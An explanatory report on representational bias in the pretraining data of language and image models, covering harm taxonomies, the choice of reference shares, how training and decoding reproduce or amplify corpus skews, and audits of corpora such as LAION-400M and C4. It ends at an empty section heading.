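# Representational bias in pretraining data: how it harms people downstream and how audits can guide evaluation

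## What representational bias in training data is, and what counts as harm

Representational bias in training data is a systematic skew in which groups of people appear in an AI model's training text and images, how often they appear, and what they appear alongside. For instance, women may appear less often than men in pictures of engineers, and speakers of a minority dialect may hardly appear at all. Researchers study these skews because models tend to reproduce them, and because chatbots, image generators and screening tools built on those models now reach a very large number of people. The field draws on machine learning, linguistics and political philosophy, and its researchers still disagree about basic questions, including what a skew should be measured against and when it counts as a harm.

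### How a model is made

Developers start with a pretraining corpus, a very large and mostly unlabelled collection of text, or of images paired with captions, gathered largely from the web. A language model trains on it by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment, with small adjustments to its internal numbers after each batch of predictions. An image generator learns to produce pictures that fit their captions. The result is a base model. A base language model can continue a text but makes a poor assistant. Developers then adapt the base model into a usable system by training it further on examples of good answers (fine-tuning) or on people's judgments of which answer is better (preference training), or by writing standing instructions for it (prompting). Finally, they deploy it in a product. Evaluation, which tests a model for abilities and faults, can happen at any of these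 stages.

Image generators are usually several models joined together. Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues (2026) describe the common design in *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models*: a text encoder turns the prompt into numbers, a core network makes the image, and a compressor lets the core network work on a smaller version of the image. Developers often use an existing text encoder that was already trained on web-scale data of its own, so a skew can enter the generator from more than one corpus.

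Pretraining corpora are too large for anyone to read in full. In *SoUnD Framework*, Díaz, Dev and colleagues (2024) examined two that developers have used widely: C4, with 356 billion tokens (words or word fragments) of web text, and LAION-400M, with 400 million image-text pairs. Reading C4 at 250 words a minute without stopping would take about two thousand years, and newer corpora are far larger. Nobody labels these corpora either, because pretraining teaches a model to predict the next word, which the text already contains. Doing without labels saves money but makes auditing harder. An auditor could count the labels in an older, labelled dataset, but a web corpus has no column for gender or religion, so the auditor has to infer who is present from pronouns, identity terms, or a classifier's prediction about a face.

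### Three faults in data

The simplest form of representational bias is scarcity. Díaz and colleagues cite image classifiers that were trained mostly on Western photographs and were less accurate on images from non-Western countries. Such a dataset may contain nothing insulting, but it has too little of some people's surroundings for a model to learn them well.

A group can also appear often in the data but in a skewed set of contexts. Women are not rare in web images, but Smith and colleagues cite an image generator whose training data was 25% women and whose output for the prompt "engineer" was about 10% women. The drop from 25% to 10% is bias amplification, meaning that the output is more skewed than the data.

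A corpus can also mention a group constantly but leave out what its members wrote. Filtering is one cause, because developers often discard pages that contain words on a blocklist to keep out pornography and abuse. Rauh, Mellor and colleagues (2022) point out in *Characteristics of Harmful Text* that one well-known blocklist includes many identity-related terms, and that some groups have reclaimed slurs. A filter that drops every page with such a word removes the community's own forum along with the abuse, but keeps what outsiders wrote in politer language. Poor internet access has the same effect before any filtering, because the writing of people who never publish online can't be collected.

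These problems need different fixes. Adding text about a group fixes scarcity but may worsen the content that appears alongside mentions of the group. Auditors can't tell from a count of identity terms that everyone who wrote about a group was outside it. This is one reason Díaz and colleagues have auditors ask who is in the data, what else is in it, and how the two are associated.

### Representational and allocative harm

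A fault in data does not by itself harm anyone. The usual terms for the harm that can follow come from a 2017 paper by Solon Barocas, Kate Crawford, Aaron Shapiro and Hanna Wallach. Allocative harm occurs when a system withholds a resource or opportunity, such as a loan or a job, from members of a group. Representational harm occurs when a system shows a group in a worse light than others, demeans it, or fails to recognise that it exists. In a keynote the same year, which Gizmodo (2017) reported, Crawford noted that "bias" already had a technical meaning in machine learning, relating to estimation and sampling errors, and that people discussed its effects on different populations much less.

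In *Language (Technology) is Power*, Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020) examined the motivations of 146 papers on bias in language systems. They found no apparent ethical concern in 32% of the papers, often only a concern about system performance, and a vague motivation or none in 16%. Allocative harm was among the motivations for 21%, yet only four papers proposed a way to measure or reduce it. Researchers commonly warned that stereotypes inside a model might one day distort the filtering of CVs, but measured only the stereotypes. Blodgett and colleagues asked researchers to treat representational harm as harmful in its own right, and to state which behaviour is harmful, in what way, to whom and why.

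The "to whom" matters because the same term can cover harms to different people. "Racial bias" in those papers could mean that a system reacted differently to names common among Black Americans, which harms the people being written about, or that it marked down posts written in African-American English, which harms the writers. Rauh and colleagues add the reader and society at large. When they classified existing benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), they found none that directly measured allocative harm.

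The two-part split is also coarse. *Back to the Communities* (2025) uses a longer list by Shelby and colleagues, which adds quality-of-service harm (the system works worse for some groups), interpersonal harm and harm to society. The classifier that fails on non-Western photographs fits quality-of-service harm better than either of the original two categories.

For representational harm itself, the most detailed recent taxonomy is by Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*. Speech act theory, which began with the philosopher J. L. Austin, treats utterances as things people do. "Can you pass the salt?" has the form of a question and the purpose of a request, and its effect is that the salt arrives. Corvi and colleagues separate a system's behaviour from its effects in the same way, and define three kinds of harmful behaviour:

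- Stereotyping presents the members of a group as alike and as different from others, and treats some trait as a mark of truly belonging. An output that calls gay men unmasculine does this. Flattering generalisations count too.
- Demeaning sets a group apart in a way that lowers it, without making the trait a test of membership, as when an output calls bisexual people "messed up".
- Erasure flattens real differences between groups, for example by denying that bisexuality exists.

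On this account, the harm is that the output further entrenches a social hierarchy, an ordering of groups that gives some of them more power, status or opportunity.

*Going PLACES* (2026) applies the same three headings to images. It had participants in the Global South probe image generators for failures. The most frequent failure was erasure, in which the generators replaced locally significant objects with the nearest Western equivalent. Prompts for ordinary streets and homes produced images of poverty and dirt, and participants in Karnataka and Punjab received images of child labour they had not asked for.

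Corvi and colleagues analyze outputs one at a time and say they leave distributions aside. "He was a doctor" harms nobody, as Rauh and colleagues observe, but a model that makes doctors male far more often than any other gender may do harm in aggregate. A skewed corpus is likely to produce this kind of pattern, so the omission matters for the study of training data. Researchers also disagree about when harm occurs. Corvi and colleagues hold that a hierarchy becomes more entrenched at the moment the system produces the output. Chien and Danks (2024) place the harm in what happens to people's thoughts and feelings, which tests of outputs alone cannot establish. Smith and colleagues give some evidence of such effects, citing user studies in which skewed images changed people's beliefs about the real make-up of groups.

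### Skewed against what?

A group's skew is *p* − *q*, where *p* is its share of the data or of the output and *q* is the share it ought to have. Nearly all the disagreement is about what *q* should be.

In the engineer example, an output with 10% women is 40 percentage points short of equal shares, but only 15 points short of the 25% in the training data. If women held 15% of engineering jobs in the country concerned, the training data would overrepresent them relative to actual employment and underrepresent them relative to equal shares.

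Smith and colleagues find both standards in use for image generators, under the names proportional representation and demographic parity, along with a third, equal output quality for every group. Generators do badly when compared with society. In one study they cite, only 8 of 43 occupations came within 5% of the actual US workforce figures. They also criticize most researchers for naming a target without saying how large a deviation is acceptable, which leaves no way to decide whether a model passes. *Who Defines Fairness?* (2026) describes a system that lets users choose uniform, US, global or self-chosen shares as the target. This makes *q* visible but doesn't establish which *q* is right.

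Some skews are harmless. US law makes men but not women liable to the draft, and a corpus in which "draft" appears mostly near words for men reflects that. A model that states the law correctly harms nobody, whatever one thinks of the law. *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon* (Blodgett, Lopez et al., 2021) found that some benchmarks ignore the difference between harmful and harmless skews. One test treats the fact that most people in Afghanistan are Muslim as a stereotype, and another depends on whether a racehorse is Scottish or American. Across the four benchmarks the paper examined, the share of tests free of such flaws ranged from 0% to 58%.

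Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fairness through Difference Awareness* that the problem is general. Of 37 fairness benchmarks for language models, 32 are based on the idea that a model should treat all groups alike. As an example of what this idea can lead to, they cite Google's Gemini, which generated images of racially diverse Nazis. Equality was the wrong reference there because the images were meant to be historical. More than half of the 37 benchmarks also don't state their reference. For example, comparing how a model completes "The woman worked as" and "The man worked as" doesn't specify whether the answers should match the world as it is or as it should be.

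A corpus that accurately reflects society can still lead to harm. Engelmann and Susser (2026), in *From Fair Representation to Just Recognition in Generative AI*, cite Safiya Noble's study of image search, in which "doctor" returned mostly men and "nurse" mostly women. The results roughly matched the US workforce at the time, but they arguably also strengthened an association that keeps women in jobs with lower pay and status. Engelmann and Susser concede that there are reasonable arguments against correcting such results, since a deliberately inaccurate picture may reduce reliability and trust. They also doubt that accuracy is well defined here, because the boundaries of groups are contested and somebody has to decide who speaks for them. Following the political philosopher Nancy Fraser, they ask whether a depiction undermines people's ability to take part in society as equals. That seems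 a better question than whether the depiction is accurate, but Fraser held that it can't be answered with a metric, so an auditor who needs a number still has to choose *q* and defend the choice.

### Intrinsic and extrinsic bias

Intrinsic bias is bias in a model's internal representations or word probabilities, apart from any task, while extrinsic bias appears in what the model does on a task. *An Empirical Study of Metrics to Measure Representational Harms* (Hosseini, Palangi and Awadallah, 2023) gives examples of tests for both. CrowS-Pairs, an intrinsic test, uses pairs of nearly identical sentences, one more stereotypical than the other, and checks which one the model assigns a higher probability. WinoBias, an extrinsic test, requires the system to work out which person a pronoun refers to, and compares its accuracy on sentences that fit occupational stereotypes with that on sentences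 that go against them.

Their own intrinsic measure shows how much depends on the recipe. They took 6,541 sentences about 13 marginalised groups, some benign and some harmful, with human ratings of toxicity. For each sentence they computed the perplexity, which is high when a model finds a text improbable, and divided it by the toxicity rating. The safety score is

S = U / (n·m),

where n and m are the numbers of harmful and benign sentences, and U counts the pairs in which the harmful sentence has the higher scaled perplexity (a tie counts as half). A score of 1 is ideal. All 24 models scored below 0.5 for every group, which sounds as if they preferred harmful text. But before the division, harmful sentences were on average slightly less probable than benign ones in every family of models. Dividing by a larger number for the more toxic sentences pulls the score down by itself.

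Intrinsic measures are attractive because a developer can apply them to a base model before anyone has decided what to use it for, but they may not predict how the model behaves. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) cites a comparison across hundreds of trained models that found no correlation between intrinsic and extrinsic scores that held reliably across settings. *A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs* (2025) concludes that intrinsic measures are not enough and that extrinsic ones may be the better guide to harm in a particular task. Part of the mismatch may come from comparing tests that measure different things, such as an intrinsic test of stereotypes about religion and an extrinsic test of toxicity towards women.

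### Two routes from data into evaluation

Data bias can be the fault that an evaluation is meant to detect, as when a tester asks an image generator for a hundred engineers and counts the women. It can also affect the tester's own tools. Large evaluations use a model as the grader instead of counting by hand, and that model can inherit bias from its own training data. For example, some toxicity detectors rate African-American English as more offensive. Díaz and colleagues warn of the same problem in the classifiers that auditors run over a corpus.

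Smith and colleagues describe CLIP, a model that links images with text, as both a text encoder inside image generators and a labelling tool in audits of them. When a generator and its audit both use CLIP, an association that CLIP learned from its training data can affect both the image and its label.

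## Theory: how corpus statistics become model behaviour

The path from corpus to model is easiest to follow in a language model, because its only training goal is to predict the next word. It does this by giving a probability to every word that could come next. (Real models work with tokens, but whole words make the argument easier to read.)

### The training loss

Training minimises a number called the cross-entropy loss. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, write it for a text of T words as

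L = −Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₍<ₜ₎),

where yₜ is the word at position t, y₍<ₜ₎ is everything before it, x is any other input, and π is the model's probability. A word that the model thought nearly certain adds almost nothing to the loss, and a word that it thought nearly impossible adds a great deal.

The same context can have different continuations in different places in the corpus, but the model has to give one set of probabilities for all of them. Suppose word w follows a certain context with frequency p(w), and the model gives it probability q(w). The average loss in that context is

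−Σ p(w) log q(w) = H(p) + KL(p‖q).

H(p), the entropy, depends only on the corpus, so training can't reduce it. KL(p‖q), the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities are from the corpus frequencies. It is never negative, and is zero only when the two are identical. The loss is therefore lowest when the model reproduces the corpus's conditional frequencies, or how often each word follows each context. The loss doesn't measure whether those frequencies are fair or match the world outside the corpus.

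A toy model shows this with numbers. Suppose a corpus has 1,000 mentions of "nurse" that come with a gendered pronoun, 800 of them female, and nothing else in the text hints at gender. If the model gives the female pronoun probability q, the average loss is

−0.8 ln q − 0.2 ln(1 − q).

The loss is lowest where 0.8/q = 0.2/(1 − q), which gives q = 0.8. It is 0.50 there, compared with 0.69 at q = 0.5 and 0.64 at q = 0.95. At q = 1 it would be infinite, because the model would give the 200 male mentions zero probability. So in the toy model, training copies the skew without exaggerating it.

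Real models only approximate this. They rarely see exactly the same long context twice, they use the same parameters for all contexts, and developers stop training before the loss reaches its minimum. Still, the approximation seems fairly good. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, examined over 1,400 snapshots of models in training, the largest with 12 billion parameters. Three simple quantities explained up to 98% of the variance in the probabilities the models gave to words: how common the word is, how often it follows the few words before it, and how close it is in meaning to its context. Nguyen (2024), in *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, built prediction rules from short word sequences in the training data. The rules' top word matched the model's 79% of the time on a collection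 of simple stories and 68% on Wikipedia.

Michaelov and colleagues also found that models rely on longer sequences as training goes on, and that larger models depart further from the statistics of short ones. This makes it harder to predict a model's behaviour from counts. A count of how often "nurse" appears near "she" averages over every kind of text that mentions nurses, while a large model can respond to the particular kind of text in its prompt. Such counts should predict behaviour best for short prompts with few other clues.

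### From probabilities to output

The text users see also depends on the decoding method, the rule developers choose for turning the model's probabilities into words. Sampling picks each word with the probability the model gave it, so a probability of 0.8 in the toy model makes 80% of the pronouns female. Many systems sample at a temperature below 1, which makes likely words even more likely. At temperature T, the system raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. At T = 0.7, odds of 4 to 1 become about 7.2 to 1, and the female share rises to 88%. A system that always picks the most likely word produces a female pronoun every time.

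The same arithmetic for other corpora, still in the toy model:

| Female share in corpus | Sampling | Temperature 0.7 | Always the likeliest word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 55% | 57% | 100% |
| 80% | 80% | 88% | 100% |
| 95% | 95% | 99% | 100% |

Always choosing the most likely word erases the difference between a slight skew and an extreme one. An auditor who knew only that the output was 100% female could not tell whether the corpus was slightly or extremely skewed. Real prompts vary, though, and the most likely word can change with context, so 100% is the extreme case. Studies have measured how much decoding settings matter in real systems.

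Choosing the most likely answer is more accurate than sampling. On the toy corpus, always guessing "she" is right 80% of the time, while sampling is right 68% (0.8² + 0.2²). Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, give a similar example with photographs of women in healthcare who could be either doctors or nurses. If the training data has twice as many nurses as doctors, the most accurate classifier labels all of them nurses. A classifier that sampled would keep the two-to-one ratio but make more mistakes. A developer who optimises only for accuracy may therefore amplify bias without any change to the data.

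Adaptation weakens the link to corpus frequencies further. Xie and colleagues explain that reinforcement learning keeps moving probability towards whatever earns a slightly higher reward, until the model is close to certain, rather than training it to match a distribution. Direct preference optimisation has a similar effect because it widens the gap between the better and the worse answer without tying either to its frequency in the data. If raters slightly favoured "she" for nurses, its probability could move from 0.8 towards 1, and if raters favoured "they", both gendered pronouns could become rare. Xie and colleagues' experiments measured a model's confidence in its answers, not social bias, so they support this prediction only indirectly. The loss argument applies most directly to base models.

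### Why scarcity is a different fault from skew

A model that has seen few examples can get a frequency wrong even if the examples are perfectly representative. If the true frequency is p and the corpus has n independent mentions, the typical error of the estimate is

√(p(1 − p)/n).

For p = 0.8, the standard error is 0.04 at 100 mentions and 0.004 at 10,000, so a hundred times more data makes it ten times smaller. The estimate can fall above or below the true value.

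Collecting more data from the same source doesn't reduce skew. If writers on the web describe nurses as female 80% of the time, another 9,000 mentions from the web will make the estimate of that share more precise, but won't move it towards 50% or towards the actual share of women in nursing. To change it, a developer has to change which texts are included or how much weight each one gets.

A corpus can both underrepresent a group and describe it in a skewed way. Díaz and colleagues found this for older people in C4, which uses old-age terms only 110,000 times. The words most associated with these terms included "dementia" and "degeneration", and the topics included assisted living and skin care. By the formula, 110,000 mentions are enough to estimate a single frequency with an error of about 0.001, but scarcity matters for narrower questions. If one mention in a thousand were about older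 people at work, the model would have 110 examples to learn from, and the error would again be about 0.04. The actual error would be larger, because text is copied between web pages and repeated mentions aren't independent.

The same pattern appears in word embeddings, an older and simpler kind of language model that represents each word as a list of numbers based on the words that appear near it. *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations* (Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst, 2019) reports that the error in the association between two words is centred on zero and varies more the less often the words appear together, so a surprising association with a rare identity term may be noise.

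### Indirect association

Counts of the gendered words next to a word, used so far to infer its gender, can mislead. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) point out in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* that "male nurse" is several times more common in text than "female nurse", because writers tend to leave out what readers will assume. Judged by those phrases alone, nursing would look like a male profession. Yet in an embedding trained on Google News, the vector for "nurse" was closer to "female" than to "male".

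This can happen because a word's vector depends on all the words it appears with. If "nurse" often appears with words that themselves appear mostly around women, its vector picks up a female association from them. Bolukbasi and colleagues call the resulting links between neutral words indirect bias. In their embedding, "receptionist" was much closer to "softball" than to "football", and they estimated that gender accounted for 67% of that association. For "pitcher", which is a softball position, the figure was about zero.

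Ethayarajh and colleagues measured how much this process adds by scoring the gender association of words in Wikipedia's text and again in an embedding trained on it. Negative scores indicate female associations, and "nurse" went from −0.190 in the text to −1.047 in the embedding. Across 68 gender-stereotyped words, the average size of the association rose from 0.253 to 0.450, while 200 neutral words showed no average change. But the female association of "doctor" shrank from −0.135 to −0.059. The researchers attribute the increases to the way an embedding compresses a huge table of co-occurrences into fairly few numbers per word. Two words that appear near many of the same words can end up closer together in the embedding than their direct co-occurrences would justify, even if they seldom appear together.

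The toy model leaves out this amplification, which happens before any decoding. It isn't clear how much of it carries over to modern language models, which are far better at using context, but related words may still influence their predictions. Michaelov and colleagues cite an experiment in which putting "airplane" before "I want to become a" made a model more likely to fill in "pilot", though they add that nobody has directly shown that similarity of meaning causes such predictions. If it does, deleting every sentence that pairs "nurse" with "she" would remove only part of the model's bias towards that pairing, and an audit that counts only direct pairs would underestimate the bias.

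### When model output becomes training data

People publish text and images that models made, and developers collect web pages for the next corpus, so a skew in one model's output can become part of another model's input. Taori and Hashimoto analysed a version of this loop in which each round adds m examples labelled by people and k examples labelled by the current model. If a newly trained model's bias differs from that of its training data by at most δ, and δ doesn't grow as the dataset does, the total drift from the original data never exceeds

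δ · (m + k)/m.

The limit is 5δ when models label 80% of the new examples and 2δ when they label half. The loop can therefore stay stable indefinitely if each model copies its data closely and people keep adding new examples.

The experiments mostly fit this. When an image classifier copied its data well, the share of pictures it labelled as dogs rose by less than one percentage point. But for photographs of activities such as cooking, in categories where women made up about 70% of the people in the data, the first model already predicted women 90% of the time. After 16 rounds, that figure rose to 97% when models labelled 80% of the new examples and 95% when they labelled half. The first round of ordinary training added 20 points, while feedback added only another five to seven. In categories that leaned male, the predictions became more male.

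Taori and Hashimoto also trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on its own sentence completions. They compared sampling with beam search, which looks for the most probable text as a whole, and counted quotation marks as a rough sign of repetitive text. Over 13 rounds, the average number per completion rose from 0.4 to 0.6 with sampling and from 2.5 to 5.7 with beam search. The share of toxic outputs with beam search fell from 14.5% to 11.5%, further below the 23% in the original data. Feedback seems to widen whatever gap already exists between the model's outputs and the original data, which doesn't always mean more harm.

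A more recent experiment looks at gender and occupation in text. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) trained a half-billion-parameter model on 27,752 biographies, divided equally among 28 professions. For five rounds, they then had the model continue the openings of real biographies and trained it on the results. Their main measure summarises how unequally the model recognises the right profession in men's and women's biographies. It rose from 13.18 to 19.38, while perplexity improved from 16.07 to 10.55.

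Proskurina and colleagues conclude that fairness gets worse before the usual warning signs appear. The first round supports this, since the gap rose to 15.84 while the model's score on a general knowledge test barely moved. The later rounds are less convincing, because the knowledge score fell from 42 to 32 over the five rounds, and perplexity was measured on each round's own training text, which was increasingly the model's own writing and so easier to predict. In a variant where the model wrote whole biographies from a few examples, the gap peaked at 18.82 in the second round, then fell to 13.45 as the model's general abilities collapsed. The study used one small model and one dataset and added no new human biographies, so the size of the effect is weak evidence of what would happen on a web where people are still writing.

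### Design choices

*Moving beyond "algorithmic bias is a data problem"* (Hooker, 2021) argues that fixing the data is not enough to address bias. Data fixes require developers to know in advance which features will cause trouble and to have labels for them, and web corpora lack these labels. Developers also make many choices about the model itself that affect how well it works for underrepresented groups, and some of those choices may be easier to change than the data.

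Such choices can affect groups unequally because training minimises the average loss. If a group accounts for 1% of the examples and starts with the same loss as everyone else, doubling its loss raises the average by only 1%. A model short of capacity or training time can therefore lose accuracy on that group with almost no effect on its overall score.

Compression is Hooker's clearest case. Developers compress a model to make it cheaper to run, either by removing many of its internal numbers (pruning) or storing them less precisely (quantization). *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models* (2020) tested both methods on an image classifier that was about 95% accurate before compression. Every level of compression made the treatment of underrepresented groups more unequal, and heavier compression had a larger effect. The learning rate, which sets how large each training adjustment is, and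 the length of training also matter. Models tend to learn rare patterns late, so stopping training early mostly loses those patterns. Differential privacy, a technique that limits the influence of any single training example, can reduce accuracy on rare groups for a similar reason.

The data is still partly responsible. A group is exposed to these choices largely because the corpus has so little about it, so scarcity and design make each other worse. But because design matters too, two developers could train on the same corpus and end up with differently biased models. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, add that data seen later in training has more influence than data seen earlier, which a simple count of mentions ignores. They also argue that matching a group's share of the data to its desired share of the output isn't sufficient, since each stage of training may amplify,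 preserve or dampen the bias. Nobody can yet predict which will happen at a given stage.

### Predictions that evidence can check

- If models copy conditional frequencies, associations in a corpus should predict associations in the model trained on it. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, report that direct co-occurrences predict 60–70% of the gender bias in two kinds of image model, which leaves room for indirect association, design choices and measurement error.
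- Changing a group's share in the data, with everything else held fixed, should change the output in the same direction. This is a stronger test than a correlation, since it rules out the possibility that something else shaped both the corpus and the model's behaviour.
- Adding more text with the same skew should make a model's associations steadier across repeated training runs without bringing them closer to equal shares. If it also removed the skew, the distinction between scarcity and skew would be wrong.
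- Lowering the temperature should increase an existing skew in a model that is otherwise unchanged. A tester can check this without access to the training data.
- Training on the same corpus with different settings should change the gaps between groups, if Hooker is right. Anyone who compares two finished models from different companies will struggle to separate this from differences in their data.

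Feedback through the web is the hardest to test. Researchers can run the loop in a laboratory, but they have no web free of model output to compare with the real one.

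## What audits of training corpora measure and find

An auditor identifies which people appear in a corpus, counts them, and measures what else appears near them. Most of the errors come from the identification step, because web corpora are unlabelled.

### Finding people in text and images

The easiest method is to search a corpus for a list of identity terms. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) searched C4 with 22 patterns for gender, sexual orientation, race and religion, such as one that matches both "woman" and "women". *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (Trhlik, Caines and Buttery, 2026) did much the same with two small corpora. In BabyLM, about 100 million words that include speech to children and children's books, male terms made up 2.07% of the text and female terms 1.03%. In a replica of the three-billion-token corpus used to train BERT, a widely used language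 model from 2018, the figures were 1.83% and 1.30%.

To learn more about who wrote the texts, Dodge and colleagues used a dialect classifier that other researchers had trained on 60 million geolocated tweets and US census data on race and ethnicity. The classifier estimates the probability that a document is in African-American English, Hispanic-aligned English, White-aligned English or something else, and the auditors assigned each document to the most likely category. The category is a guess about the text's language and doesn't establish the writer's identity.

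For *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) collected 10.3 million websites with an "about" page and extracted topics, occupations and locations from what the owners wrote about themselves there. In a hand check of 200 pages, about 91% of the country labels were correct. They left out race and gender, which people state less often on such pages.

Audits can also look up names. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) matched names in web text to Wikidata, a public database that records many people's gender and place of birth. This method finds only people prominent enough to have an entry.

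For images, an auditor needs one model that draws a box around each person and another that labels that person. The labels are based on appearance, since a photograph doesn't show how someone identifies.

### Measuring association

Once the people have labels, the auditor compares how often a group and a topic appear together with how often they would do so by chance. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) expresses this as

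PMI(i, t) = log [P(i, t) / (P(i) · P(t))],

where P(i) is the share of items that involve identity i, P(t) is the share that involve topic t, and P(i, t) is the share that involve both. Suppose a dataset has 10 million captioned images, of which 3 million show only women and 100,000 have "engineer" in the caption. If the two were unrelated, 30,000 images would have both. If only 15,000 do, the ratio is 0.5 and the PMI, with natural logarithms, is −0.69. Zero would mean no association.

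Relative change starts from a group's baseline share:

Δ = (share among items with the topic − baseline share) / baseline share.

If a group makes up 4% of the people in a dataset and 6% of those in images with crime-related captions, Δ is (6 − 4)/4 = 0.5, or +50%. When Δ and PMI are calculated from the same set of items, they contain the same information, because PMI = log(1 + Δ). A Δ of +50% is a PMI of 0.41.

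Neither measure shows how large the group is. If chance predicts 0.5 images with both features and the dataset contains one, the PMI is 0.69, the same as when chance predicts 30,000 and the dataset contains 60,000. Auditors therefore usually require a minimum count before they rely on a high score. The maximum relative change also depends on the baseline. A group with half of all images can at most double its share (+100%), while a group with 2% could reach +4,900%, so the percentages for large and small groups aren't easy to compare.

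### People in LAION-400M

Girrbach and colleagues conducted the most complete audit of an image dataset. They used the 376 million image-text pairs from LAION-400M that were still online in September 2022, about 91% of the original.

A detection model first drew 277 million boxes around people. The researchers set it to accept uncertain cases because they preferred false detections to missed people. They dropped every box with a side shorter than 30 pixels, since below that size automatic gender labels no longer matched human ones reliably. This left 199.9 million boxes in 107.5 million images. When a person checked 200 images, the boxes were fully correct in 82.5% of them. Another 10% had a box around something that wasn't human, and 7.5% missed a person.

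To classify gender, the researchers used three models that can describe images to label a sample of 3 million boxes as female, male, mixed or unclear. They picked 100,000 boxes, nearly all of which the three models had given the same label, and used most of these to train a smaller classifier that labelled the whole dataset. They trained a second classifier for seven categories of race or ethnicity in a similar way, but started from images whose captions contained words for the relevant countries and peoples.

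The gender classifier was right on 97.2% of held-out examples and the race classifier on 87.4%. Those examples are easier than the dataset as a whole, because the three models had to agree on nearly all of them. A better check is the set of 648 images that two people labelled independently. Neither of them called a person male whom the classifier had called female, or the reverse, though the classifier sometimes guessed a gender from clothing when most of the person was hidden. For race and ethnicity, Cohen's kappa was 0.638 between humans and the classifier and 0.654 between the two humans, on a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. If all the labels were equally common, both values would mean agreement on about 70% of images.

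The classifier agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other, but the labels are still uncertain. Annotators and the classifier often disagreed over who was White, Latino or Middle Eastern, and over who was Middle Eastern or South Asian, so figures for these groups deserve more caution than figures for men and women.

About 42% of the boxes contained men and 35% women. White people were the largest labelled racial or ethnic group at about 28%, roughly four times as many as Black people, the next largest. Race or ethnicity was unclear in more than half of the boxes, so White people made up well over half of the rest.

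Girrbach and colleagues then took all images with any of 63 crime-related words in the caption and compared the people in them with the baseline:

| Group | Change from baseline share | PMI |
|---|---|---|
| Men | +57% | 0.45 |
| Middle Eastern | +206% | 1.12 |
| Black | +51% | 0.41 |
| Southeast Asian | +20% | 0.18 |
| Latino | +19% | 0.17 |
| South Asian | +13% | 0.12 |
| White | −22% | −0.25 |
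| East Asian | −22% | −0.25 |

The PMI column is calculated with the formula above. The men's figure is larger than it looks beside the others because men already appeared in more than half of the images that showed only one gender. An increase of 57% puts them in more than three quarters of the single-gender images with crime words.

A caption with a crime word may describe a victim, a judge or an actor in a crime series rather than a criminal, and the count includes all of these. But captions for some groups were also more negative overall. A standard sentiment scorer rated 40% of the non-neutral captions for Middle Eastern people as negative, the highest share of any group. Men appeared in more images than women, and a larger share of their non-neutral captions was negative (33% compared with 21%).

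To find topics they hadn't chosen in advance, the researchers had a model describe each person, grouped the descriptions into themes, and ranked the themes by PMI. Middle Eastern men were most associated with Islam, weapons and the military, and Southeast Asian women with markets, fruit and vegetables. The themes for White people included men's health, ageing, pregnancy and flowers, which the researchers read as a sign that the dataset treats White people as the default. Some of these links may come from the labelling, because the race classifier was trained on images that the researchers found through regional words in captions.

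### C4 and later text corpora

The audit of C4 by Dodge and colleagues became the model for later audits of text corpora. They found that 51.3% of the pages they sampled came from servers in the United States. India had 3.4% as many pages as the US, and Nigeria had 0.03% as many, though both have tens of millions of English speakers. These figures probably exaggerate the gap, since a Nigerian business can host its site on a US server. A dialect classifier labelled 97.8% of documents as White-aligned English, 0.07% as African-American English and 0.09% as Hispanic-aligned English.

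Dodge and colleagues also counted positive and negative words in paragraphs that mentioned certain ethnic groups. Of the sentiment words near "Jewish", 73.2% were positive, compared with 65.7% near "Arab". The gap was 4.5 percentage points in the corpus's *New York Times* articles, and there was none in its Al Jazeera articles. A developer could therefore change this association by changing the mix of websites, though they doubted that this method could control many biases at once.

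In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) ran the same dialect classifier over 12 open corpora. African American Language, their broader term for the dialect, was the most likely label for between 0.007% and 0.18% of documents in general-purpose corpora. Unlike the C4 audit, they also asked three native speakers with training in linguistics to read a sample of the C4 documents the classifier had picked out.

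| Classifier's probability | Documents in C4 | Share with features of the dialect, according to readers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5–0.6 | 41,930 | 44.7% |
| 0.6–0.7 | 12,913 | 36.3% |
| 0.7–0.8 | 4,319 | 36.7% |
| 0.8–0.9 | 922 | 30.9% |
| Over 0.9 | 120 | 23.0% |

The more confident the classifier was, the more often it was wrong. Many of the documents it mislabeled were lists of search terms or rappers' names. Weighted by the number of documents, the readers' judgments suggest that about 25,000 of these 60,000 documents really contained the dialect. The classifier must also have missed some documents that contained it, but the check can't show how many. It seems safe to conclude that C4 contains very little of the dialect, but the exact percentage is uncertain.

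Some of the genuine-looking text came from hip-hop lyrics or companies' social media accounts, neither of which shows how people ordinarily talk. Deas and colleagues also report that more than a quarter of the texts may be inappropriate for a model to produce. That figure is much less reliable, because the three readers hardly agreed on what was appropriate (a kappa of 0.188) and agreed on what was a stereotype slightly less than would be expected by chance.

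Developers sometimes audit their own corpora. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) includes a short bias analysis of FineWeb, a 15-trillion-token collection of English web text. The words "man" and "christian" were overrepresented, but the associations for gender, religion and age were mostly weak. The most skewed ones linked religion with dating, in phrases such as "jewish singles". In FineWeb-Edu, a much smaller selection of educational pages, the most skewed associations were instead pairs such as "man" with "king" and "woman" with "pregnancy".

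### Languages other than English

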